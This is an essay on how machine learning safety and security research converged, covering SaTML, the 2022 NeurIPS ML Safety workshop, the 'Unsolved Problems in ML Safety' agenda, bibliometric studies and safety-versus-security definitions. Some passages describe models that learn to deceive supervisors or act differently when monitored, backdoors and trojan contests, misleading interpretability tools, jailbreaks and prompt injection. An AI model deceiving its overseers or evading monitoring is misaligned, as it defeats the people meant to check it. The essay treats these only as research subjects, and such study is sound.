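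Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with extreme risks, helped pay for this series throughout. It recommended $3,000 for the 2021 workshop under its focus on potential risks from advanced AI, as it had for the 2017 security workshop. It also sponsored a best paper award in 2020, although neither safety nor long-term risk appears in that year's call for papers.

### A conference for secure and trustworthy machine learning

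All the workshops from 2019 to 2021 asked for papers of about four pages and published no proceedings. In May 2022, Papernot announced a three-day conference with papers of up to 12 pages (*2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2022). Papernot chaired the first programme committee with Patrick McDaniel, who had helped organise the 2019 workshop. The conference first met in February 2023.

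The chairs aimed to understand the weaknesses inherent in machine learning systems, study robustness, and help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community" devoted to trustworthy systems. Besides ordinary research papers, they asked for papers that organise existing knowledge in a field and for position papers on controversial issues. Both kinds of paper would have suited a discussion of how safety and security are related.

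In the plan, Papernot listed 11 areas of interest, including attacks, defences, privacy, fairness and accountability. Only one, "Securely and safely integrating ML into systems", mentioned safety. In the call for the third meeting, held in Copenhagen in April 2025, IEEE changed this to "Secure and safe machine learning in practice" and kept the aim of a unified community.

That topic is also one of eight in IEEE's call for the fourth meeting, held in Munich in March 2026. The organisers described their subject as the security, privacy and fairness of learning systems. Konrad Rieck, who leads a research group on machine learning and security, chaired the programme with Rachel Cummings of Columbia University, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026).

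The 2026 call does not define "safe" and has no topic on alignment, reward hacking or oversight. A method for keeping a car away from pedestrians could fit under safe machine learning in practice, but research on how a car learns what its passengers want would be harder to place. AISec's organisers went further that year by giving safety its own heading.

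## The Machine Learning Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022

NeurIPS hosted a Workshop on Machine Learning Safety on 9 December 2022, two months before Papernot's new conference first met. The workshop treated attacks on models as an ordinary part of its subject. Its scope came from a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety" and included some work on attackers in each part.

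Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI wrote the agenda. Steinhardt and Schulman had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set security aside in 2016. Five years later they described the agenda as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems, and security was one of the additions.

### The four parts

Hendrycks and colleagues defined machine learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". A long-tail risk is a rare event with serious consequences. The definition does not specify whether an attacker, bad luck or a poor design causes the event.

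| Part | Aim | Subjects with an attacker | Subjects without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Withstand hazards | Adversarial examples, including visible and unforeseen attacks | Extreme events; changing conditions |
| Monitoring | Identify hazards | Malicious use; backdoors | Unfamiliar inputs; honest answers; unexpected abilities |
| Alignment | Steer systems towards human values | People who game an imperfect objective | Learning values; avoiding side effects |
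| Systemic safety | Reduce hazards in a system's surroundings | Machine learning for cyber defence | Forecasts and advice for decision-makers |

The workshop's four parts covered most of what security researchers were presenting at the time, apart from privacy. Of the 14 papers at AISec in 2022, nine would have fitted the four parts and the other five were on privacy. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and ethics but left it outside their scope. The organisers of the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR had included privacy under assurance.

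The stop sign also appears in the agenda, as an example of a simple object with a long tail of unusual cases. A sign may be tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED display. Sometimes a car should ignore a stop sign, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. In those cases a classifier can identify the sign correctly and the car can still do the wrong thing, so training on more images of signs with stickers or snow would not be enough.

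### Why an attacker is a safety problem

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly argue that good objectives do not protect a system from attackers. Engineers might build a car whose objectives exactly match those of its passengers, but an attacker could still fool its cameras or take over the ordinary software it runs on. A resulting crash would harm the passengers just as much as one caused by bad objectives. Some future models may also be too dangerous to spread, in which case their owners will need computers that nobody can break into.

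Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a backdoor in a face recognition system that lets anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery into a building. A less obvious concern was that models might hide behaviour that no attacker had planted. An agent trained to win human approval might learn to deceive its supervisors because deception earns more approval, and might behave differently when it detects monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this to the cars Volkswagen built to cheat emissions tests.

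Examples of such an agent were scarce in 2021, but backdoors are easy to plant. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed contests in which some researchers hide backdoors and others look for them, partly as practice for finding hidden behaviour in general. However, a planted backdoor may be much easier to find than deception that develops during training, so a detector that finds every planted backdoor might still miss such deception.

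The agenda's discussion of learned objectives repeats Goodfellow's 2017 comparison between reward maximisers and attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended regularly testing learned reward functions for loopholes, and said monitoring could help where robustness failed.

Hendrycks and colleagues also used the history of security as a warning. The Internet's designers built an academic tool with neither safety nor security in mind, and decades of patches had not fully repaired it. They expected safety to become similarly difficult to add to machine learning if researchers put it off.

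### Preparing for an attacker and for bad luck

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that researchers might be able to unify work on attacks with work on rare events, since a system built for the worst case may also cope with bad luck. A short inequality shows when this is true. Let S be a set of changes to an input x, and let P be any distribution of accidental changes that all belong to S. Then

E[ ℓ(f(x + d), y) ] ≤ max ℓ(f(x + d), y),

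where the average on the left is over accidents d drawn from P, and the maximum on the right is over every d in S. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so a model with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss under any such accidents.

The condition is that S contains the accidents. In most research on adversarial examples, S was the set of changes with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, which are usually too small to see. Snow on a stop sign changes the image by far more than ε, so a model that resists every attack in S may still misread a snow-covered sign.

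The agenda asks for a broader S, the set of allowed perturbations, mostly for security reasons. Malware does not have to resemble a harmless program as long as it gets past the detector. Someone uploading a copyrighted picture can rotate it, and a filter designed for tiny pixel changes will miss it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to study visible attacks and attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. A broader S would be more realistic for both safety and security, but it would also be much harder to defend against, and defences were already failing against the smaller set.

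They suggested making up some of the difference by giving defenders more realistic advantages. A self-driving car has several cameras, and an altered sign may look inconsistent from different angles. An attacker who can only query a private model knows less than one who has a copy. Defences could also change while in use, as Goodfellow had recommended at ICLR in 2019.

### Watching for misuse

Security researchers had long built detectors for spam and intrusions. The agenda extends the idea to people who misuse a capable model, for example to write propaganda or plan a cyberattack. These people have a reason to try new methods, because the model's owner can recognise familiar ones more easily. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted systems that detect unusual behaviour, switch the model to a safe fallback and alert a person.

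They warned that operators would learn to ignore a detector that raised too many false alarms. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of the malicious ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The detector will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had asked for false alarm rates for much the same reason.

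Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect any of the four parts to work alone. They drew the parts as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and called the picture highly simplified. If four layers each missed one hazard in five, and their failures were independent, only one hazard in 625 would get past all four. That is a reasonable hope for accidents. But an attacker looks for the hazard that gets past every layer, so the failures are no longer independent and the one-in-625 estimate does not apply.

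### A field that already existed

Systemic safety was the most unusual of the four parts because it mostly concerns using machine learning to protect other things. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed models that detect intruders, find weaknesses in code and eventually repair them. They expected machine learning to make hacking cheaper and reduce the specialist skill it requires. They recommended clearly defensive research because attackers might gain an advantage over defenders.

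To support this, they wrote that there was "very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity". But the Deep Learning and Security Workshop, founded in 2018, was devoted to exactly this subject. AISec had been publishing similar work for longer, and Carlini had helped lead both workshops. The claim is easier to defend as a comparison with the enormous amount of deep learning research on images and text. The agenda also cites several security papers on detecting malware and phishing. Even so, it presents cyber defence as a neglected area for machine learning researchers to enter and does not mention that a community was already meeting on it every year.

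### Organisers, speakers and call

NeurIPS's *Workshops* page lists five organisers: Hendrycks, Carlini, Steinhardt, Krakovna and Song. Krakovna had helped organise Safe Machine Learning in 2019, and Song had helped run security workshops in 2017, 2019 and 2021. No earlier safety-branded workshop had as much security experience among its organisers. *CAIS Field Building* lists the workshop as a past project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs.

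The description on the NeurIPS page follows the agenda closely and mentions attackers or misuse under three of the four headings:

- **Robustness** means reliability "in the face of adversaries and highly unusual situations".
- **Monitoring** includes detecting malicious use.
- **Systemic safety** includes using machine learning against cyberattacks, as well as to help people cooperate and to improve the decisions of public servants.

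The alignment heading, which covers building models that represent and safely optimise human values, is the only one that does not involve an attacker. The 2017 alignment workshop mentioned adversarial data under one of its three challenges, and the 2019 organisers did not list adversarial examples among their topics.

The organisers' invitation was narrower than their subject. They wanted to bring together researchers "from machine learning communities" and did not name security as a field they hoped to attract. The 2019 organisers had named it, and the 2021 ICLR workshop was meant to connect the two communities. In the NeurIPS description, the organisers also don't ask authors to state a threat model.

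That July, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues led a seminar on the security of machine learning at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They said the field still lacked a comprehensive theory or design method, and invited people from both machine learning and information security to look for one. A researcher could have discussed the same new attack on a neural network as security research at Dagstuhl and as safety research at NeurIPS later that year.

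The workshop ended its invited programme with a live panel of the invited speakers (NeurIPS, *Live Panel Discussion with the Invited Speakers*, 2022). NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists the speakers as Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh. Sharon Li is known for work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, Bo Li for work on attacks and defences, and Sadigh for work on robots that learn what people want, so together they covered most of the scheme.

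Three other workshops at the same conference covered related subjects. TSRML, which Bo Li also helped organise, dealt with security, privacy and fairness. A workshop on distribution shifts invited examples from hospitals, schools and wildlife conservation, with no attacker involved. A workshop on trustworthy robotics listed both "information system security" and safe learning around people among its topics. The safety workshop was the only one of the four to include both cyber defence and human values in its call for papers.

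### Prizes for discussing existential risk

The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, an unusually large sum for a one-day workshop. According to the fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, published before the 30 September deadline, half would go to the best papers and half to papers that discussed how their work related to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". The organisers wanted these discussions to engage with existing arguments about the risk or with strategies for reducing it.

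Researchers who had never written such a discussion could consult *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide published in June. It acknowledges that many people consider existential risk from AI unlikely, with some estimates in the single digits over the next century, but argues that researchers should take the hazards seriously in advance. It also criticises the existing literature for lacking a grounded discussion of risk, and uses concepts from hazard analysis in other fields to provide one.

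The organisers believed that theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise existential risk and discuss it openly. Nothing in the calls for the earlier workshops contradicts this. In the 2016 call for Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, existential risk appeared only in a sponsor's name, and the 2021 organisers asked for "futuristic concerns about AI safety" without explaining the phrase. The closest precedent was Safe Machine Learning in 2019, where Krakovna and the other organisers openly wanted to connect near-term and long-term safety but did not pay anyone to write about extinction.

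The organisers were less open on the conference's own website, where the workshop description mentions long-term and long-tail risks but not existential ones. A NeurIPS attendee who chose workshops from that page would have seen wording only slightly bolder than in 2016. The organisers used plainer language in announcements that mostly reached people who already followed AI safety.

One drawback of paying for a discussion of risk is that a researcher with a finished paper on adversarial examples could add an appendix about existential risk and compete for the money without changing any experiments. The judges could assess the quality of the argument, but not whether it had influenced the research. Still, few machine learning researchers had needed to make such an argument before, and writing one may lead some to choose a different project next time.

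The Center for AI Safety later estimated how cost-effective the workshop had been. It expected contenders to shift their later research only very slightly towards the subjects it considered most important. In its model, a workshop with $75,000 less in prizes would have produced about 70% of the benefit for about a third of the total cost. These estimates rest on informal guesses about how many people a given prize attracts, but they suggest that the organisers offered more prize money than they needed to.

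### What the papers were about

"All's Well That Ends Well: Avoiding Side Effects with Distance-Impact Penalties", by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, won one of the best paper awards, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. The paper addresses negative side effects, the first problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and involves no attacker. Griffin and colleagues studied penalties that discourage an agent from changing its surroundings but still let it finish its task.

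The difficulty is that finishing a task also changes the surroundings. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box by the direct route, which breaks a vase, or 8 points for a slower route around it. Moving the box counts as a change of size 1 and breaking the vase as a change of size 5. If the designers subtract λ points for each unit of change, the robot's options are worth:

| Option | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
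| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route | 10 − 6λ | 10 | 4 | −50 |
| Slower route | 8 − λ | 8 | 7 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase if there is no penalty for change, and it does not move if the penalty is very large. It takes the slower route only when the penalty weight λ is between 0.4 and 8. That range depends on how the designers measure change, so Griffin and colleagues looked at measures made for this purpose. A reviewer at a security workshop would have had trouble seeing how the paper was relevant.

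The newsletter *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* described 15 of the papers on the day of the workshop. These are only a selection, but they are a better sample of the programme than a single prize winner. The table sorts them by the four parts, using the newsletter's short descriptions.

| Part | Papers | Subjects | Suited to a security venue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | 3 | Images that are easy to attack; attacks on malware detectors; weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning | 2 |
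| Monitoring | 7 | Detecting adversarial inputs; an image generator's safety filter; misleading an interpretability tool; unfamiliar inputs (2); a circuit inside a language model; predicting performance at larger scale | 3 |
| Alignment | 5 | Tasks that no reward can express; changing goals; alignment of organisations and states; safety rules in rewards; debate | 0 |
| Systemic safety | 0 | – | 0 |

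Five of the 15 papers (33%) would therefore have suited a security venue, or six (40%) if the paper on inverse reinforcement learning dealt mainly with attacks. Either share is close to the 40% of papers on adversarial examples at the 2019 safety workshop and far below the 82% on security at ICLR in 2021. The full programme may well have had a larger share of security work, because the newsletter's writers mostly covered alignment and their selection of "the most interesting" papers included one by a colleague.

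The row for systemic safety could also include two papers counted elsewhere. The malware paper is about whether malicious software developers could fool detectors built from language models. It counts as robustness here because Hendrycks and colleagues used evasion of malware detectors as an example of that problem, but it is also about cyber defence. The paper on organisations and states could equally be classed as systemic safety.

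Some of the alignment papers would have been out of place at any earlier security meeting. Skalse and Abate gave examples of instructions that no reward function can capture, such as always remaining able to return to the starting point. Another paper tested debate, a proposed oversight method in which a person judges arguments for opposing answers, and found that it did not help people answer questions better.

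The monitoring papers are harder to assign to one tradition. The safety filter in Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures, blocked only 17 concepts, so users could easily get around it. The interpretability paper showed that someone can alter a network so that feature visualisation, which makes pictures of what parts of a network respond to, gives a misleading result. A security researcher would describe this experiment as an attack by whoever supplies the network, while the newsletter's writers were more interested in whether an advanced AI might one day do the same to deceive its creators.

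### Joining the fields or renaming one of them

There is a good case that the scheme joined safety and security. Experienced security researchers helped write it, and its reasons for combining the two include the need for learned rewards that withstand attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also adopted some of security's stricter habits by asking for attacks that the defender has not foreseen and contests in which both sides adapt. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised one such contest alongside the workshop, the Trojan Detection Challenge, with $50,000 for researchers who could find backdoors designed to be hard to detect.

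On a less generous reading, safety researchers gave a new name to work that others were already doing. Papers on backdoors could count as monitoring, and papers on adversarial examples as robustness, without any change in method. The Center for AI Safety itself describes trojans as a growing concern for "the security of ML systems", on a page about its efforts to expand AI safety research. Counting such papers as safety research makes the field look larger than if it included only people who had set out to prevent accidents or misaligned goals.

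Security researchers had some reason not to feel included. The call did not mention them, the agenda left out their workshops on cyber defence, and privacy was missing. The organisers of the 2023 ICLR workshop on backdoors listed TSRML as a related meeting but not the safety workshop held at the same conference as TSRML, although the safety workshop's scope included backdoors.

There is some evidence that the renaming led alignment researchers and researchers who study attacks to work on the same problems, which would make the change of name itself matter less. The paper on misleading feature visualisation, for example, used an attack to test a tool that alignment researchers rely on. Such papers were a minority, though, even in a sample chosen by people interested in alignment. Most of the others addressed a problem from one tradition and were connected to the other only by appearing at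 the same workshop.

### How the scheme was used later

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) applies the same four parts to a problem it calls "safety and security", one of ten it sets out for researchers to solve by 2050. But it covers only systemic safety, monitoring and robustness there, and puts alignment under a separate problem about harmful goals. This split almost exactly matches the one in the NeurIPS call between the parts that mentioned attackers and those that didn't.

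"Ten Hard Problems" also gives systemic safety a more traditional meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly wanted to use machine learning to help defend computers, while "Ten Hard Problems" recommends established software security methods to protect the computers that AI systems run on. A security engineer with no background in machine learning could contribute to protecting those systems immediately.

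The Center for AI Safety continued the contests. According to its newsletter *AISN #28*, more than 125 teams made over 3,400 submissions to the 2023 trojan competition at NeurIPS. The competition added a track on red-teaming language models, in which teams tried to make a model misbehave. ChatGPT users had been doing this for fun since its release a year earlier, in the week of the 2022 workshop.

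## People and papers that crossed between the venues

Three of the five organisers of the 2022 safety workshop, Jacob Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini and Dawn Song, had already organised security workshops. They were among the few regulars who worked at both kinds of workshop between 2016 and 2022.

### Who worked where

The table covers 15 people and is based on organiser lists, programmes and programme committees, including those of AISec in 2017 and the Deep Learning and Security Workshop (DLS) in 2018 and 2020. "IEEE" in the table refers to DLS. A dash means no known role, but the reviewer lists are incomplete, so a dash is weaker evidence than an entry.

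| Person | Security conferences | Security workshops at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2017–2020 | Joint workshop, ICLR 2021 | Safety-branded workshops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Steinhardt | – | Organiser 2017, 2018, 2019 | – | Organiser 2016 (twice), 2017 (twice), 2022 |
| Nicholas Carlini | AISec: committee and paper 2017, editor 2021; IEEE: paper 2018, co-chair 2020, keynote 2022 | Committee 2017; organiser 2020 | – | Reviewer 2019; organiser 2022 |
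| Ian Goodfellow | IEEE: steering committee and keynote 2018 | Speaker 2017 | – | Speaker 2016, 2017, 2019 |
| Dawn Song | IEEE: steering committee and keynote 2018 | Organiser 2017, 2019 | Organiser | Organiser 2022 |
| Bo Li | IEEE: committee 2018 | Organiser 2017, 2019 | Organiser | Speaker 2022 |
| Xinyun Chen | AISec: editor 2022 | Committee 2017 | Organiser | – |
| Percy Liang | – | Organiser 2017, 2019 | – | Organiser 2016 (twice) |
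| Doug Tygar | AISec: committee 2017 | – | – | Speaker 2016 |
| Dan Hendrycks | IEEE: panellist 2023 | – | Paper | Organiser 2022 |
| Adrian Weller | – | – | Paper | Organiser 2016 (twice), 2017, 2019 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | – | – | – | Organiser 2016, 2017 (twice); speaker 2019 |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | – | – | – | Organiser 2019, 2022 |
| Nicolas Papernot | AISec: keynote 2018; IEEE: committee 2018 | Organiser 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020 | – | – |
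| Battista Biggio | AISec: organiser 2017; IEEE: committee 2018, chair 2020 | – | – | – |
| Konrad Rieck | AISec: committee 2017; IEEE: committee 2018, steering committee 2020 | – | – | – |

Hadfield-Menell and Krakovna appear only at safety-branded workshops, while Biggio and Rieck appear only at security venues. All four helped run the meetings on their own side. Carlini worked on both sides, chairing the IEEE programme with Biggio in 2020 and organising the safety workshop with Krakovna in 2022.

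Several alignment researchers also have no known role at a security venue. Two of them gave talks at the 2017 alignment workshop, *Learning Reward Functions* (Leike, 2017) and *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (Evans, 2017).

Xinyun Chen reviewed for the 2017 security workshop and was the first-named organiser of the 2021 workshop on security and safety. The next year Chen returned to a purely security role, co-editing *Proceedings of the 15th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (Demontis, Chen and Tramèr, 2022).

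### Which way people moved

Security researchers spoke at safety workshops more often than safety researchers spoke at security ones. The invited speakers at four safety-branded workshops are known: the Barcelona meeting of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, the 2017 alignment workshop, Safe Machine Learning in 2019 and the 2022 safety workshop. People known mainly for work on attacks gave five of the 19 invited talks (26%): Goodfellow gave three, and Tygar and Bo Li gave one each.

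In the other direction, even the joint workshop in 2021 had no invited speaker who was mainly an alignment researcher. People who worked on security or robustness gave all eight known IEEE keynotes from 2018 to 2022. Allan Dafoe, who spoke about international security and AI at the 2017 security workshop, was probably the closest to an exception.

This difference follows from how the organisers defined their subjects. Safety organisers included attackers among the dangers their field covered, so they had an obvious reason to invite researchers who studied attacks. Security organisers had no similar reason to invite researchers who studied side effects.

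Among organisers, the first moves went the other way, from safety to security. Steinhardt and Liang started with reliability in 2016 and then helped to run security workshops in 2017 and 2019. Song and Li started in security and took part in safety workshops only in 2021 and 2022.

Most of the other organisers of the security workshops already knew each other from security research. In September 2017 the US Army Research Office held a workshop on adversarial learning in Palo Alto. *Welcome* (McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues, 2017) lists seven organisers, six of whom went on to organise a security workshop at NeurIPS or ICML within two years.

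Papers crossed less often than people. Weller, a regular organiser on the safety side, co-wrote a paper on explaining a model's uncertainty that appeared at the 2021 workshop. Chen and colleagues also accepted "Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier", whose title combines distribution shift with attacks. Only a few of the 50 titles combine the two subjects.

### How researchers counted safety papers

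Several studies have examined thousands of papers rather than a few dozen organisers. Each first needed a definition of safety, and that definition largely determined how research on attacks was classified.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) of CSET, Georgetown's policy research centre, looked for clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They used a map of science that groups papers by which ones cite each other. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI, and kept 13 after reading titles. They then read a random sample of abstracts from each and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant to safety. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

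| Area | Contents | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Almost only adversarial examples | 4,406 | 29% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors, with some AI for cybersecurity | 967 | 6% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification, with some adversarial examples | 781 | 5% |
| Interpretability | Two clusters | 5,004 | 33% |
| Reward learning | Three clusters, mostly about robots learning from people | 4,039 | 27% |

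By this count, the two clusters mainly about attacks make up 35% of the safety literature, partly because of the keywords used. Toner and Acharya searched for "adversarial example" and "machine learning security" but left out "distributional shift" because researchers use that term in many areas of machine learning. Papers about attacks, such as putting a sticker on a stop sign, were therefore easier for them to find than papers about natural changes in conditions, such as snow.

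Toner and Acharya found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in a cluster of 1,268 papers and books about the future of AI, separate from the eight clusters. It was the second most cited work there, after Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. They estimated that 41% of that cluster was relevant to safety.

This is the best evidence in these studies that the two literatures were separate. Papers on adversarial examples mostly cited each other, while the paper that defined safety for machine learning researchers was in a cluster with books on superintelligence. The method exaggerates the separation because it puts each paper in a single cluster, even if researchers in several fields cite it.

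CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* describes 18 clusters of research on "trustworthy AI", a term under which it includes adversarial attacks alongside privacy and fairness.

Estimates of the field's size are just as hard to compare. Toner and Acharya thought safety might be less than 1% of AI research, while Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reports a later Georgetown figure of 2%. A change of method may explain part of that increase. The Georgetown group behind the 2% figure explains in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* that it had to write its own definition because the field had no authoritative journal or standard category.

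Attacks are much less prominent in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers linked to 11 influential works. They found 2,783 papers this way and kept 383. They excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI.

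Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. Adversarial attacks were the third least common, and noise and outliers the most common. But their database search could not have found a paper on data poisoning that never used the words "safe", "robust" or "align", and many security researchers would have had no reason to mention safe AI as a motive. The review therefore measures how much attack research was described in the language of safety.

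Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts. Attacks and defences formed one of four groups, separate from safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and a broad group on people and society. They took the group on attacks as a sign that cybersecurity was becoming part of technological safety. The fact that it was separate could equally mean that people who studied attacks used their own vocabulary.

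### Co-authors, and a different divide

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers together, which helps show whether two communities mix. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labelled authors by the keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people with the same label. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

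Roytburg and Miller's two groups were safety and ethics, however, so their result provides little evidence about security. Their data includes security researchers, but under the labels of safety or ethics. The safety keywords include "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", and the ethics keywords include "data privacy". Roytburg and Miller also treated Papernot's conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning as a venue for safety and ethics, and kept 112 of its 130 papers. Someone there who attacked chatbots could count as a safety researcher, and someone who protected training data as an ethics researcher.

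Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of the effect comes from a few authors having very many co-authors. The same caution applies to Carlini and Song, who connect safety with security in the table above but were also unusually active in general.

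Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, likewise compared safety with ethics. They used a language model to judge how deeply each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and classified 95.4% as not engaging with it in any depth. They counted backdoors and adversarial attacks as safety subjects. None of the 59 papers that seriously connected the two fields covered adversarial robustness, compared with about 20% of the papers that did not engage.

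Studies from the security side can also leave out safety. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) analyses the papers cited in 37 overviews of AI security and acknowledges that this selection may not fully capture safety and alignment. None of these studies measures how often safety and security researchers write together or cite each other. Roytburg and Miller's method could measure this if someone replaced its ethics keywords with security ones.

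### Two ways to draw the boundary

Some researchers have asked whether the distinction makes sense. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed answer in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. At least seven of the paper's 25 authors, including Song and Bo Li, had organised the 2021 ICLR workshop or had papers there. The paper cites that workshop as evidence that the two communities differ.

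Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by what needs protection. Safety protects the outside world from harm by the system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. An attack can involve both. If an attacker uses a sticker to make a car misread a stop sign, the breach of the system's integrity is a security failure and the resulting crash is a safety failure.

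In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and Bob can repeat the calculation to see whether the message has changed.

Suppose the message is 40 and the checksum is the sum of its digits, 4. If noise turns the message into 47, Bob gets 11 and knows something is wrong. But an attacker can change the message to 90 and the checksum to 9, and Bob won't notice. Real checksums are more complicated, but an attacker can recalculate them in the same way. To stop this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared with Bob.

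The two boundaries differ on the case of a criminal who asks a chatbot to write malicious software. Lin and colleagues count preventing this misuse as security, because the criminal acts on purpose. Qi and colleagues treat it first as a safety problem, because the harm falls on people outside the system, and also as a security problem when the criminal tries to get around the chatbot's refusal.

### The case for keeping them apart

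Lin and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks need different tools. A team that confuses the two may choose the equivalent of a checksum when it needs a secret key. A clear boundary also helps funders and regulators see which risks they have covered.

Intent is often hard to establish, though. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which ordinary users try to provoke a system out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The system receives the same input whether the person is malicious or curious. A model that learns to deceive its supervisors is also hard to classify. Lin and colleagues give hackers, criminals, states and insiders as examples of adversaries, so a deceptive model would come under safety. Yet it could defeat a test designed only for accidents, much as the attacker defeats the checksum.

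A stronger argument for separation is the difference between average-case and worst-case guarantees. Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens by accident once in a million requests. A chatbot with a million requests a day would fail this way about once a day, but an attacker who knew how to trigger the failure could cause it on every attempt.

Some researchers want people to judge a safeguard separately against accidents and attacks. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even if a determined attacker can get around it. People who looked only at attacks or only at ordinary use would either wrongly dismiss the training as useless or trust it too much, respectively.

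The difference matters less when a single failure would be catastrophic, because safety researchers then need worst-case guarantees too. Qi and colleagues accept this and say that such systems need robust security.

They also describe what happens when an institution uses one word for both subjects. American rules on medical devices already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the regulator had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models, and none of the five referred to attacks on the model. Translation adds to the problem, since Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas.

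These examples show that organisations should name both subjects, but not that different people should work on them or that researchers should meet separately. A regulator could hire one team to cover both, with a checklist for each.

### The case for joining them

The main reason to combine safety and security is that a failure in one often causes a failure in the other. A hijacked car can crash, and a chatbot that too readily follows instructions in its input is open to prompt injection. An emergency stop also needs protection, because an attacker may disable it first. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend managing both kinds of risk together, although they distinguish sharply between them.

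One can accept all this and still want separate specialists. Lin and colleagues compare an AI system to a building, which needs both sound foundations and good locks. A burglar may damage the foundations, but locksmiths and structural engineers still have different skills.

Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. Qi and colleagues argue that the safeguard is itself something to protect, so breaking it is a failure whatever the chatbot then says. They are replying to critics who say jailbreaks hardly matter because a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are too crude to be dangerous. Learning to protect the safeguard now would be useful later, when models may know more dangerous things. A separate security view can add work like this, which a researcher concerned only with present harm might have skipped.

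The other reason to combine the fields is that they share methods. Researchers in both use red teams, train models on difficult inputs, and want tools that show how a model reaches its answers. Goodfellow's comparison between attackers and reward maximisers is a further reason for them to study the same weaknesses.

Two teams can use the term "red teaming" for different tests. Qi and colleagues note that early red teams for language models seldom tried the attacks that security researchers considered standard. A model could pass such a test and still be easy to break, so Qi and colleagues want each red team to state its threat model.

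Methods that help with one problem can make the other worse, as adversarial training does when it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Qi and colleagues also cite Moayeri and colleagues, who found a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with natural changes in the data. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that a defence attackers had already beaten still helped a classifier cope with everyday image corruption. A security workshop would probably have rejected that defence, though a car maker worried about snow might have wanted it.

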